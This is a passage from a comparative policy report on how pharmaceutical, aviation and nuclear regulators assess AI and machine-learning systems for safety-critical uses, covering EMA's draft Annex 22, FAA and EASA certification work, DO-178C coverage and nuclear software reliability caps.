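Regulators who ask for determinism may want to be able to repeat a decision, inspect how the model reached it, or confirm that the model in use is still the one the firm tested. Controlling changes to the model seems the most important, because every test result in the file applies only to the version tested. For example, a 94% score describes how one version of the network performed on one kind of vial.

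Drapeau makes a similar argument. Drug companies already validate biological tests and other processes whose results vary. Validation works because the process stays close enough to the one the company tested, and because the company will notice if it doesn't. Many firms cannot promise this for a language model they use over the internet, because the vendor can change the weights, hidden instructions or safety filters whenever it chooses, possibly without telling anyone. The draft requires firms to put a tested model under change control and watch for unauthorised changes, which is hard to do when the model runs on someone else's servers.

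A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep one version for as long as it likes. The draft excludes this arrangement as well as chatbots that vendors update every month, so the clause does not make the most important distinction, which is whether the firm controls when its model changes.

Change control also has to cover how a firm uses the model. In the deviation-grading case, the company had moved an unchanged model to a new site, and it now requires a formal assessment before any such move. The draft already deals with this. It treats a change to the process as a possible reason to retest, and it requires firms to monitor whether the inputs still resemble those for which they approved the model.

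Repeatability matters less. It makes testing quicker, since one run per test case is enough, but developers can still measure a variable model by running more trials. The draft requires relatively little inspectability even of the models it allows. A heat map shows which part of a photograph mattered, but not what rule the network applied there.

Dropping the determinism requirement would not be enough to allow language models, because they have trouble meeting several of the draft's other requirements. Drapeau points out that a firm usually cannot inspect the training data of a model it bought, so it cannot prove that the data did not include its test cases. This problem looks smaller than Drapeau suggests, because the draft allows firms to collect test data after training has finished. An incident report written last week cannot have been in the training data of a model released last year,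 although a very similar report might have been.

Confidence scores are a more serious problem. The developers can check whether about 90% of the vials that the network scores at 90% are cracked. A language model's probabilities describe how likely a piece of wording is, so a fluent falsehood can be given a high probability. Asking the model to explain itself does not help much, since the explanation is more text and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

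### Industry's objections

The consultation closed on 7 October 2025. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments, but this total is a poor guide to how many organisations objected, because the form allowed only one topic per comment. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), a professional body, alone submitted more than 25.

ISPE (2025) wanted firms to be able to use adaptive models, variable models and language models in critical applications, as long as they evaluated the models rigorously and justified their use on the basis of risk. It warned that the exclusion would hold back innovation. It also objected to dividing uses into critical and non-critical, and thought the annex should build on existing international guidance, which sorts models into three levels by their effect on product quality.

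This is a fair criticism of the scope clause. A model that decides alone whether to release a batch and a model that offers a second opinion to two experts could both count as critical under the draft, though the first is far more dangerous. ISPE is less convincing on how firms would prove that a language model was safe. It suggests measures such as relevance and coherence, but the packaging site's wrong risk grades would probably have scored well on both. It also suggests calibration, which is better because it compares the model's stated confidence with how often the model is right.

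ISPE also wanted the annex to specify what regulators need but not how to achieve it. For instance, ISPE would keep the principle that test data must be independent but delete the two suggested ways of ensuring this. That would give firms more freedom, but inspectors would find it harder to tell whether a firm had kept the data apart.

Before the draft came out, the European drug companies' federation (EFPIA) argued in *Application of AI in a GMP / Manufacturing environment* (2024) that existing GMP rules on validation, risk and change control could handle AI with some additions to Annex 11. By February 2026, six industry associations, including EFPIA, were asking EMA, among other things, for the possible use of language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework.

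Klimas points out that trained staff, like generative AI models, do not give identical outputs for identical inputs. Factories deal with this by testing staff on known challenges, retesting them periodically and intervening when their performance drifts. Klimas would treat a variable model the same way, in addition to the usual validation of the software around it.

The comparison between models and people works well for measuring performance but less well for predicting failures. Klimas concedes that a model's unexpected behaviour can be more abrupt and systemic than a person's. Ten copies of a model have the same weaknesses, so they don't catch each other's mistakes as ten inspectors might. Klimas also accepts that models may have to be kept out of some decisions, such as irreversible decisions to release a batch.

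Drapeau would have firms test the person and the model together. The draft already goes some way towards this, because it lets a firm test a model less if a human makes the final decision and the firm monitors how consistently that person performs. Drapeau suggests checking whether reviewers can spot a fabricated reference or an altered fact under realistic time pressure, which is sensible and much better than a general course on AI risks. But the reviewers at the packaging site approved grades that each looked plausible, and the error was visible only across hundreds of them, so someone also has to look at the totals.

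### The regulators' response

At the February meeting, the regulators told the associations that they were still listening and had no position. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' working group, went further in a May interview with O'Connell (2026), published as *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. He said the drafting group's main task was to decide whether the text could move away from distinguishing deterministic from probabilistic models, and focus instead on how a model affects patients and products and how firms could reduce the risk.

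EMA then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* set out questions for it in advance, including how reliably guardrails (controls that block or flag bad outputs) catch invented data, what should happen when they fail, and what evidence would show that they work. It also asked whether some critical decisions are ones for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. If so, a risk-based rule could still include a narrower categorical exclusion.

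EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three industry bodies, EFPIA, ISPE and the Parenteral Drug Association, as leading all six topics. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but the people presenting the evidence mostly represented the firms that want to use the technology. These presenters know the factories best, but they also have a stake in the outcome. The first day of the workshop was open and the second was for the drafting group alone. EMA expected the workshop to produce a report.

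According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors plan to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026. In February, EMA had expected the final document to be published by then. Pharmaceutical Online was still describing the annex as a consultation draft in November, so publication could well be delayed until 2027. The exclusion is still the regulators' only published position, although the workshop suggests that they are seriously considering an alternative.

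### The FDA's credibility framework

ISPE urged EMA to look at the FDA's graduated approach. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI and medicines, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It requires a company to show that a model is credible, meaning there is enough evidence to trust its output for one particular job, and it excludes no type of model.

The process has seven steps. The company states the question that the model will help to answer. It then defines the model's context of use, which is the model's exact role and any other evidence that will help to answer the same question. It assesses the risk, writes a plan for establishing credibility, carries out the plan and documents the results, including any departures from the plan. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate for that context of use.

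IFPMA explains that the risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and on the consequences if the decision is wrong. For the vial network, the consequences are severe because a wrong decision could lead to a patient receiving a contaminated injection. If the network is the only check for cracks, its influence is also high, and the company needs strong evidence. If people also inspect every vial, the network has less influence and the company needs less evidence. A company without enough evidence can collect more, add controls, or give the model a smaller role.

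A language model would go through the same steps. It might well fail them for a high-risk job, but the company would have to test it to find out. The framework also draws no sharp line between critical and non-critical uses, although a company still has to judge how much influence is too much, and it has an incentive to set that limit high.

The two documents differ in scope. The FDA's guidance covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, while Annex 22 covers day-to-day work in factories. The FDA can still act on AI in a factory under its ordinary manufacturing rules, and it did so in April 2026. Drapeau reports that it sent a manufacturer a warning letter with a separate subsection on the inappropriate use of AI. The manufacturer had used AI to generate specifications and master production records (the instructions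 for making each batch), then used them without adequate review by its quality unit, the department responsible for approving them.

The violation was the missing review. US rules already made the quality unit responsible for such documents, whoever or whatever wrote them, so the FDA did not need a rule about AI. But the FDA acted only after the documents were in use, and its inspectors had to judge whether the review had been adequate. Under the European draft, an inspector might have been able to object to the use of a language model without assessing the review. That would depend on whether writing a specification has a "direct" impact on product quality when a person is supposed to check it, which the draft leaves unclear.

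## Aviation: rules that exclude machine learning without naming it

No aviation rule bans neural networks from aircraft. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, the FAA expects the existing performance-based regulations to be adequate for trained models. The trouble is with DO-178C, because tracing and other steps in it lose their meaning when a developer applies them to a trained network. The FAA writes in *Technical Discipline*, a page on its work in the field, that assuring the safety of machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

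### How DO-178C works

The software's design assurance level (DAL) determines how many of DO-178C's objectives the developers must meet and how many must be checked by someone other than the person who did the work.

| DAL | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With an independent check | Code that the tests must run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, and each condition shown to matter |
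| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

At levels A to C, developers turn the aircraft's requirements into software requirements, refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and write code they can trace back through each step.

Developers also write their tests from the requirements, without looking at the code. They then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests ran. Suppose a warning should sound when the wheels are up and the aircraft is below 500 feet. One test in which the warning sounds may be enough to run every statement, as level C requires. Level B requires a second test in which the warning stays silent. Level A requires evidence that each condition affects the result, which takes three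 tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels up, and one with only the aircraft low.

If some code never runs during testing, the developers have to find out why. They may have missed a test or a requirement, or a programmer may have added a function that nobody asked for. Coverage is therefore mainly a way to find unintended behaviour.

### A small network and the same objectives

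The avionics maker Collins Aerospace has taken a real neural network through the FAA's approval process. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe it as a compact network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed a lot of computation. (Cofer works for Collins.)

A simplified version could have three inputs (the aircraft's weight, the air temperature and the wind), two layers of ten units, and one output, the suggested altitude. Training sets 140 weights and 21 offsets that the units add to their totals, 161 numbers in all. The program that uses them is a few dozen lines long. It multiplies, adds, and replaces any negative total in the two layers with zero.

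Engineers can trace the code to the low-level requirements that define the model, such as "multiply the fourth input of unit 7 by 0.318", but they cannot trace the value 0.318 to the requirement that the software suggest a good altitude. According to the FAA, the learned model takes the place of the lower-level requirements, and the designer cannot derive it from the higher-level ones.

Coverage fails because the program does the same arithmetic for every input, so one test runs every line. With twenty units, some totals will almost certainly be negative and others positive, so that test probably also covers both outcomes of the decision about negative totals. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise note that a single test case can give 100% coverage. The developers could replace all 161 numbers with random ones and would probably still get 100%.

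In an ordinary altitude program, a bad rule for heavy aircraft in very cold air might have its own lines of code, and a coverage tool would flag those lines if no test ran them. In the network, the same mistake is spread across numbers that every test uses, so the tool would not flag it.

| Evidence | Ordinary altitude program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Tests against the function's requirements | Useful | Useful |
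| Tracing from code to requirements | Explains why each line exists | Stops at the weights |
| Review of the detailed design | A reviewer can follow the logic | A reviewer sees 161 numbers |
| Structural coverage | Reveals code that no test has run | Complete after about one test |
| Checks on running time and memory | Useful | Useful, and easier because the arithmetic never varies |

Tests against the requirements are unusually strong here because the old algorithm can supply the right answer for any input. Testing 100 values of each input gives a million combinations, which is manageable. Suppose the network's answer is within 100 feet of the right answer at every tested point, and neither answer can change by more than 50 feet between any point and the nearest tested one. Then the error cannot exceed 100 + 50 + 50 = 200 feet anywhere in the range.

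That argument would not work for a network that detects runways in camera images, because it has hundreds of thousands of inputs and there is no algorithm to supply the right answers. DO-178C's objectives do not distinguish between the two networks, and neither does the single row in the rail standard.

Collins deliberately chose a DAL D function that gives advice the pilot can decide whether to follow. At that level, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing from code to requirements, so the steps that lose their meaning for a neural network mostly do not apply. Collins still had to give the FAA the network's design, its training data and process, its intended operating conditions and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle unusual questions on one project. The approval shows that the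 FAA will accept a neural network, but not how a developer could get one approved at level C, where the difficult objectives begin.

### How formal methods got in

Aviation's software rules have changed before to fit new techniques. RTCA, a US standards body, issued the software standard DO-178C in 2011 with supplements on model-based development (DO-331), object-oriented programming (DO-332) and formal methods (DO-333). Each supplement adds, changes or removes objectives for developers who use the technique it covers.

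Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that software meets a requirement for every permitted input. Under the previous edition, DO-178B, a developer who wanted to use proofs instead of tests had to negotiate their use with the regulator as an alternative method. Airbus did so for some of the software on the A380. DO-333 replaced such negotiations with a standard route.

A proof does not run any code, so it cannot measure structural coverage. DO-333 lets developers replace that measurement with other evidence that serves the same purpose. They must show that the proofs fully cover each requirement, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows and no superfluous code. They must also justify the method of proof and still run some tests on the real hardware.

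The supplement for machine learning would have to do something similar, but this is harder because an inspector can learn less from a network's weights than from readable code, whereas proofs provide more information about a program than tests do. For small networks, proofs of the kind mentioned under rail might still help. The 200-foot limit above depends on knowing how fast the network's answer can change, and engineers can calculate an upper bound on that rate from the weights. The FAA plans research into formal and numerical methods for trained models, although the roadmap does not list DO-333 among the standards that the agency might extend.

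### The FAA's line between learned and learning AI

The FAA's earlier *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* described AI algorithms in general as evolving and non-deterministic, which made them look incompatible with assurance practices that require repeatable results. The 2024 roadmap more carefully separates static models, which it calls *learned AI*, from adaptive models, which it calls *learning AI*.

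A developer can assure a learned model before it is used in flight. The developer may later retrain it on flight data, but each new version needs its own assurance, which limits how often the model can be updated. Nobody can check every version of a model that keeps learning in use, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA thinks this might need new regulations, perhaps with recurrent certification, and has given it low priority. In 2024 it expected models that keep learning to remain at an early research stage for more than three years. It thought internationally agreed methods for learned models in highly critical functions might be possible in three to five years (2027 to 2029).

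Until then, the FAA wants experience from less dangerous uses. DAL D might be appropriate even for a system whose failure could send a small drone out of control. On an airliner, loss of control would normally be catastrophic and call for DAL A, so the same network could be acceptable on the drone but not on the airliner. This seems right, since the drone carries no one.

The FAA is also working with NASA on a different way to judge software, called the Overarching Properties. A developer would argue, by whatever method it chose, that the software has three properties. *Intent* means that the specified behaviour is the behaviour people need. *Correctness* means that the software does what its specification requires. *Innocuity* means that anything else the software does is harmless. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest of these to show for AI, which makes sense, because structural coverage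 was supposed to help show it.

This is much closer to an outcome rule than DO-178C is. Its drawback is that an inspector has to judge an argument each time, instead of checking whether the developers completed a known set of steps.

The roadmap's timetable included a draft policy statement on AI in certification by the end of 2024 and position papers on particular uses in early 2026. It gave no date for an advisory circular, the kind of document in which the FAA recognises a standard method of compliance. A newer research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, was published in June 2026 but covers work that ended in September 2024. It evaluates methods for verifying uses such as autonomous flight control and still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence.

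### EASA's levels and proposals

EASA began earlier, with a first roadmap in 2020. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the European approach as standards first and the American one as applications first.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by its relationship with the people using it. Level 0 systems gather and analyse information without a link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person, as the altitude adviser does. Level 2 systems take some decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees them. Such a system might change the altitude itself while the pilot watches. Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention at the time.

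These levels measure authority, which differs from criticality. A display that shows a pilot where the runway is in thick fog only assists, but a wrong display could be catastrophic. EASA therefore considers both. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it will initially accept only components below DAL B that learned offline from labelled examples. This would exclude a trained network from the most critical functions however well it performed, so for now EASA has a categorical exclusion as well as the de facto one in DO-178C. EASA intends to revisit the limit as assurance methods improve.

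Below that limit, EASA replaces the broken chain of requirements with what it calls learning assurance. Developers set requirements for the data, document where the data came from, and keep the test set separate. They must also quantify how well the model will generalise, meaning how much worse it might do on new inputs than on the data they used. Developers could calculate this fairly easily for the altitude network. For a vision network, the mathematical bounds are often too loose to be useful, so developers depend mostly on testing.

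EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act and aims to create a general framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes EASA as wanting to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reports that EASA plans to cover knowledge-based systems, hybrid systems, generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, later.

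In Halldale's trade magazine article *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says the proposal also rules out learning during operation. Developers would have to retrain a model offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change, much as the FAA would require.

A general framework does not affect aircraft until someone links it to the rules for aircraft. EASA planned to make that link in a second proposal during 2026. Its September 2026 conference paper lists the first proposal, but not the second, among recent work.

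EASA has moved faster on guidance. In June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, which explains what the agency expects to ask of applicants but is not a rule. Comments were open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3. EASA's announcement does not mention generative AI, which the previous issue had put in the hybrid category and left for later.

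Symbolic AI is old but may still be important in aviation. In the previous issue, EASA observed that the industry's high safety standards were leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based methods, which are easier to trace.

### The unfinished standard

Both regulators are waiting for a standard that could do for machine learning what DO-333 did for formal methods. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324.

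The draft adds a new layer between the aircraft's requirements and the code. For the altitude network, the developers would specify the range of weights, temperatures and winds, show that the data cover that range, train the model, and verify its accuracy on separate data. They would then apply DO-178C to the code as before. They would also have to show that the model on the aircraft's computer behaves like the one they trained, since that computer may do the arithmetic slightly differently from the one used for training.

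The first issue will cover only non-adaptive models from supervised learning, at DAL C or below, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting. Reinforcement learning is deferred to a second issue. SAE's first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee was aiming for publication in June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report, published that month, still listed ED-324 as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's schedule, gives June 2027 as the target for a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

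| Document | Status | What it covers | What it leaves out or postpones |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | Plan, July 2024 | Learned AI, starting with less critical functions | Methods for learning AI |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, November 2025 | Supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Reinforcement learning, knowledge-based, hybrid and generative AI; learning in operation |
| Concept Paper Issue 03 | Proposed guidance, June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | EASA's announcement names no generative AI |
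| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft | Static models from supervised learning, up to DAL C | DAL A and B, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, adaptive models |

The regulators are not sure they want this standard, even for the models it covers. EASA worried that it would arrive too late. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's more basic objection was that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model, whereas the FAA wants to evaluate the model that flies. The FAA would have applicants set requirements for measures such as the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure, and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. The committee's reply, in effect, is that its process already includes performance thresholds.

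The FAA's argument is stronger. Developers have decades of experience with which programming practices lead to sound code, but far less with which training practices lead to sound models, so a well-run process is weaker evidence for the soundness of a network than for that of a conventional program. But performance measurements depend on good test data, and an inspector can judge the data only from how the developers chose them, so a usable standard will need evidence of both process and performance.

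### The pilots' objections

Pilots' unions think regulators are already going too far in accepting AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) jointly argue that AI should offer options, never a single fixed outcome, show how it selected them and with what confidence, and let the pilot choose. They also want pilots to be able to override any automation that uses AI output. They consider "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or trace, unsuitable for use on board, in air traffic control or in maintenance.

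In comments to Halldale on EASA's proposal, the ECA also warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This objection applies to all of Level 2, and even more strongly to Level 3.

Much of the unions' position is hard to dispute. They object to regulators trying to build "trust" in AI as if it were a brand, and the FAA, too, avoids the word in its roadmap. The unions also want AI certified to the same standard as any other system. This could mean that a network has to be equally safe, which both regulators already accept. It could also mean that someone has to be able to trace how the network reached each answer. Even the altitude adviser would fail that requirement, although it only makes suggestions and engineers could test it across its whole range. The unions' text supports the second reading, which would turn DO-178C's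 accidental exclusion of machine learning into a deliberate one.

The unions have an interest in keeping authority with pilots. They also represent people who will be on board when the software fails, and who may be blamed. They write in their paper that if a pilot and an AI system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable for it.

### What the accident record shows

The best argument for keeping DO-178C's requirements is that aircraft software has an excellent record. Very few accidents have come from coding faults, and John Rushby, a computer scientist who has long worked on software assurance, is among those who credit DO-178 practice for this. Airliners have flown for decades with software in their flight controls, which provides evidence from service that most industries lack.

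It is evidence about the whole system, though, and not about each objective. The same companies that trace every line of code also install duplicate computers, investigate small incidents and employ cautious engineers, and trained pilots catch some failures before they become accidents. Structural coverage might prevent many faults or hardly any, because nobody has run the experiment of building airliners without it. It is therefore hard to say how much safety a regulator would lose by accepting something else for a neural network, or how good the replacement has to be.

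The record also provides little evidence about whether the specifications were right. MCAS, a function on Boeing's 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS was conventional, deterministic software, and it did what its specification required. But it relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. The crashes killed 346 people.

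Boeing did not class a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, because it had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic therefore did not stop Boeing from relying on one sensor. In the terms of the Overarching Properties, the software correctly implemented the wrong intent. DO-178C could not have caught this error, because its objectives take the aircraft's requirements as given. Tracing would have confirmed that each line of MCAS served a requirement, and full coverage that the tests had run each line.

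The crashes are evidence against treating determinism and traceability as proof of safety, but the argument sometimes made from them, that process rules do not work, goes too far. They do not show that DO-178C fails at its main job of finding coding errors, and they give no reason to think that a neural network would have done better. A network trained to lower the nose whenever that one sensor read high would have done the same. Because the code was traceable, engineers could afterwards establish exactly what MCAS did and change it, so that it compares two sensors and acts only once each time the readings call for it. With a trained network, they would have had to retrain it and then look for whatever else had changed.

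The accidents are also relevant to the pilots' demand for an override, because the MAX had one. The Ethiopian crew used the switches that cut off MCAS's control of the tail, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail back by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the first crash. A Level 2 system would depend on pilots in the same way, so its developers would need to test whether real crews can notice a wrong action and undo it in time.

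## Nuclear power: simple software, capped claims and independent backups

Nuclear regulators ask for software written about as carefully as an airliner's, and they also limit how far a plant may rely on it. This limit matters most for the reactor protection system, which monitors conditions such as pressure, temperature and neutron levels and shuts the reactor down when one crosses a threshold. A computer can do this job, but regulators usually want a backup that works differently in case the software is wrong.

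### What IEC 60880 asks for

IEC 60880 is the international standard for software that performs category A functions, the ones a nuclear plant depends on most to prevent or limit an accident. It is a process-based standard, first published in 1986. Developers work from written requirements through design to code, and a separate team verifies each stage. An appendix gives detailed advice on how to write the code.

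Many regulators treat that advice as close to compulsory. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) is a common position of 11 regulators and technical bodies from nine countries. It requires developers to justify every exception to the appendix and always follow a further set of coding rules. It is not a regulation, and an alternative may sometimes be good enough, but the members expect alternatives to be hard to justify.

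Many of the rules make timing predictable. The program should run in a fixed sequence as far as possible, it may not allocate extra memory while running, and a separate hardware timer must detect if it gets stuck. Other rules keep the structure simple, with small modules, few connections between them and no programming tricks. Both kinds of rule make the program easier to verify, because people can follow every route through it and trace each part to a requirement.

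Suppose a utility trained a small neural network to shut down a reactor based on twenty measurements, and fixed its weights before use. The network would do well on criteria about timing, but badly on almost all those about what its calculations mean.

| Rule in the common position | Could the network meet it? |
|---|---|
| Run in a fixed sequence | Yes, it does the same arithmetic every time |
| Claim no memory while running | Yes |
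| Carry little information from one cycle to the next | Yes, if it judges each set of readings separately |
| Have complete and unambiguous requirements | Only if someone can define every condition that calls for a shutdown, and then an ordinary program would probably do |
| Give each variable a single meaning | Probably not, since one internal value can contribute to many decisions |
| Keep the paths from inputs to outputs as separate as possible | No, the network mixes its inputs |
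| Make the code traceable to the requirements | No, tracing stops at the weights |

The utility might argue that the rules on code don't apply to the weights because the weights are data. That argument would probably fail, because the task force defines software to include all data that determine how the system carries out its calculations.

None of these rules forbids AI by name, but the task force considers that its positions "remain applicable" to AI, including machine learning, which in effect excludes AI from the highest safety class. The class below covers systems that matter for safety but are not essential to it. Regulators can relax many of the rules for these systems, and developers can sometimes use functional tests and a good service record to make up for missing information about how the software was written.

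### The cap at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, which started generating power in 1995, was the first British reactor with a computer-based primary protection system. However well the developers did their work, they could claim no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands for that system. IEC 61508 has a grade, SIL 4, for functions more reliable than that, so the British approach in effect keeps a single computer-based system out of that grade.

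A plant needs a second protection system when the computer alone can't meet its safety target. Suppose a fault that requires a shutdown happens once in ten years, and the target is that protection should fail after such a fault no more than once in 10 million years. If the computer fails once in 10,000 demands, the failure rate with the computer alone is 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years, which is 100 times too often. Adding a second system that fails no more than once in 100 demands would meet the target. If the fault happens only once in 1,000 years, the computer meets the target by itself. Sizewell B's secondary system therefore covers the more frequent faults, and it uses hardwired magnetic logic instead of software.

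The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If engineers gave both systems the same wrong limit, both would fail together, however different their hardware. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software therefore wants functional diversity wherever possible, which means detecting the same problem in different ways. When a coolant pump stops, for example, one system could act on low flow and the other on high temperature. The task force also recommends considering a simple, non-computerized design for the second system.

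Developers are not allowed to claim high reliability by combining several weak computer systems. If four networks each missed one demand in ten and their failures were independent, all four would miss the same demand only once in 10,000. But networks trained on similar data tend to fail on the same cases, so the real rate could be much higher.

### A rule about a class, with testing underneath

The cap works like a categorical exclusion, except that it rules out certain claims about the software's reliability rather than the software itself. Good test results do little to support a claim above the limit, and developers must still provide evidence for any claim below it.

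Statistical testing is one way to support a reliability claim. Testers generate simulated demands at random, in the proportions they expect in service, run them through the finished system and count the failures. They need about 30,000 demands in a row without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most one in 10,000. The task force recommends such tests where practicable, in addition to evidence about the product, the development process and the competence of the staff.

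Developers could presumably run 300,000 tests and ask for a claim ten times stronger. The task force would treat that claim "with extreme caution", which is a little less strict than a cap. The caution is reasonable because running more tests does not resolve doubts that apply to all of them, such as whether the simulated demands resemble real ones and whether the testers are right about how the software should respond.

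Evidence about the development process has a different weakness. A British safety case for software has two "legs", one showing that the developers did excellent work and the other providing independent checks on the result. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which the consultancy Adelard wrote for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), found that the guidance does not make clear what each leg should prove, and Adelard could read it in three ways. The report also found little theory connecting particular techniques, such as code review, to a particular failure rate.

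If nobody can calculate how much a careful process reduces the failure rate, a cap set at a round number that everyone knows in advance is better than a fresh negotiation for each plant. The same uncertainty is a reason not to read much into the exact number. One in 10,000 is an engineering judgement, and a regulator could probably have defended one in 5,000 about as well.

### The American version

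The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its approach on a type of failure instead of a reliability figure. Protection systems usually have several identical channels, so that one broken sensor or circuit board does not disable the whole system. But if every channel runs the same program, one mistake in it can disable them all at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Under an NRC policy that dates from 1993, a company applying for a licence must go through the accidents the plant is designed to withstand, assume that the protection software fails in each one, and work out whether the plant would stay within acceptable limits. If it would not, the plant needs another way to do the software's job, one that the same mistake is unlikely to affect. That could be a separate automatic system, or an operator acting by hand if there is enough time. Since 2023 the NRC has also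 been willing to consider arguments based on how much risk the failure adds.

A company can avoid some of this analysis by showing that the common-cause failure need not be considered further. A draft guide from the US industry's trade association, NEI (2021), refers to three ways of doing so under the NRC guidance of the time: building diversity into the system itself, testing a device that is simple enough to test thoroughly, or using another method that the NRC has approved. The twenty-input network would not be simple enough, because even 100 values of each input would give 10<sup>40</sup> combinations, compared with a million for the altitude adviser described under aviation.

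The American approach should be easier to extend to AI than the British one, because nobody has to agree on how often a network fails. The company would assume that the network fails and show that the plant would still be safe. Deciding which failures to assume would be difficult, because a network that controls equipment might fail to act or might do something harmful that no one had thought of.

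### How much credit AI can have

In 2024 the NRC, ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which they label as neither requirements nor guidance. It sorts uses of AI by how much the system does without people and by how serious its failure would be. The regulators write that nobody can yet calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. They conclude that it is hard to trust such a component with "any level of integrity", and that the safety of the whole system may have to come from the conventional parts around it.

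Conventional software can be credited with a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands, but on this view AI can be credited with almost no reliability. This seems too pessimistic for narrow tasks, where developers already measure error rates. It is more convincing for open-ended tasks, where nobody knows whether the test cases represent the situations the system will face.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), also written for ONR, takes a more moderate position. Adelard thinks an AI component cannot currently be shown to be as reliable as conventional software, except perhaps in the simplest applications. Its reasons, also familiar from aviation, are that tests on some inputs reveal little about the inputs between them and that retraining to correct one mistake can cause others.

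Adelard does not rule out AI in nuclear plants. British law requires operators to reduce risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, so an operator can justify an unreliable component if it removes more risk than it adds and the remaining risk is tolerable. The 2024 paper gives the example of workers who handle radioactive material through gloves fixed into the wall of a sealed box. An AI system that did the handling might occasionally damage the box, but if that risk is negligible compared with the radiation dose the workers avoid, the plant is safer with the AI.

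American rules also leave room for AI. According to the NRC, a review of its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides found the framework "generally sufficient" in October 2024. An NRC data scientist made much the same point in Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). But "sufficient" here means that the rules do not block an application, not that they set out how to get one approved. NRC slides list eight categories of possible gaps, including software for critical applications and start-up test programmes that may leave out AI. Existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill these gaps.

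Sweden's regulator has been more cautious about acting. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a literature review for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, found plenty of interest in AI but little guidance on which method or data to use for a given job. It recommended further research and common safety requirements. The authority saw no need for specific measures in the short term and plans to keep watching. But as a member of the task force, it has already agreed that the strict software rules apply to AI in safety systems.

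### Maintenance and inspection

Regulators are most open to AI where people or other equipment can check its output before anyone relies on it. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through realistic proposals together. All the proposals used static models trained on labelled examples.

In one proposal, a network examines X-ray-type images of welds and picks out those with defects. A second network decides which defects need action. A human specialist reviews every image flagged for action, but only a sample of those the system has cleared. The target, which is the current industry standard, is to find 90% of the defects that need action, with 95% confidence. Finding all 29 such defects in a test of 29 would just meet it. This target is much less demanding than one failure in 10,000, and it is achievable because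 other layers of protection stand between a bad weld and a release of radioactive material.

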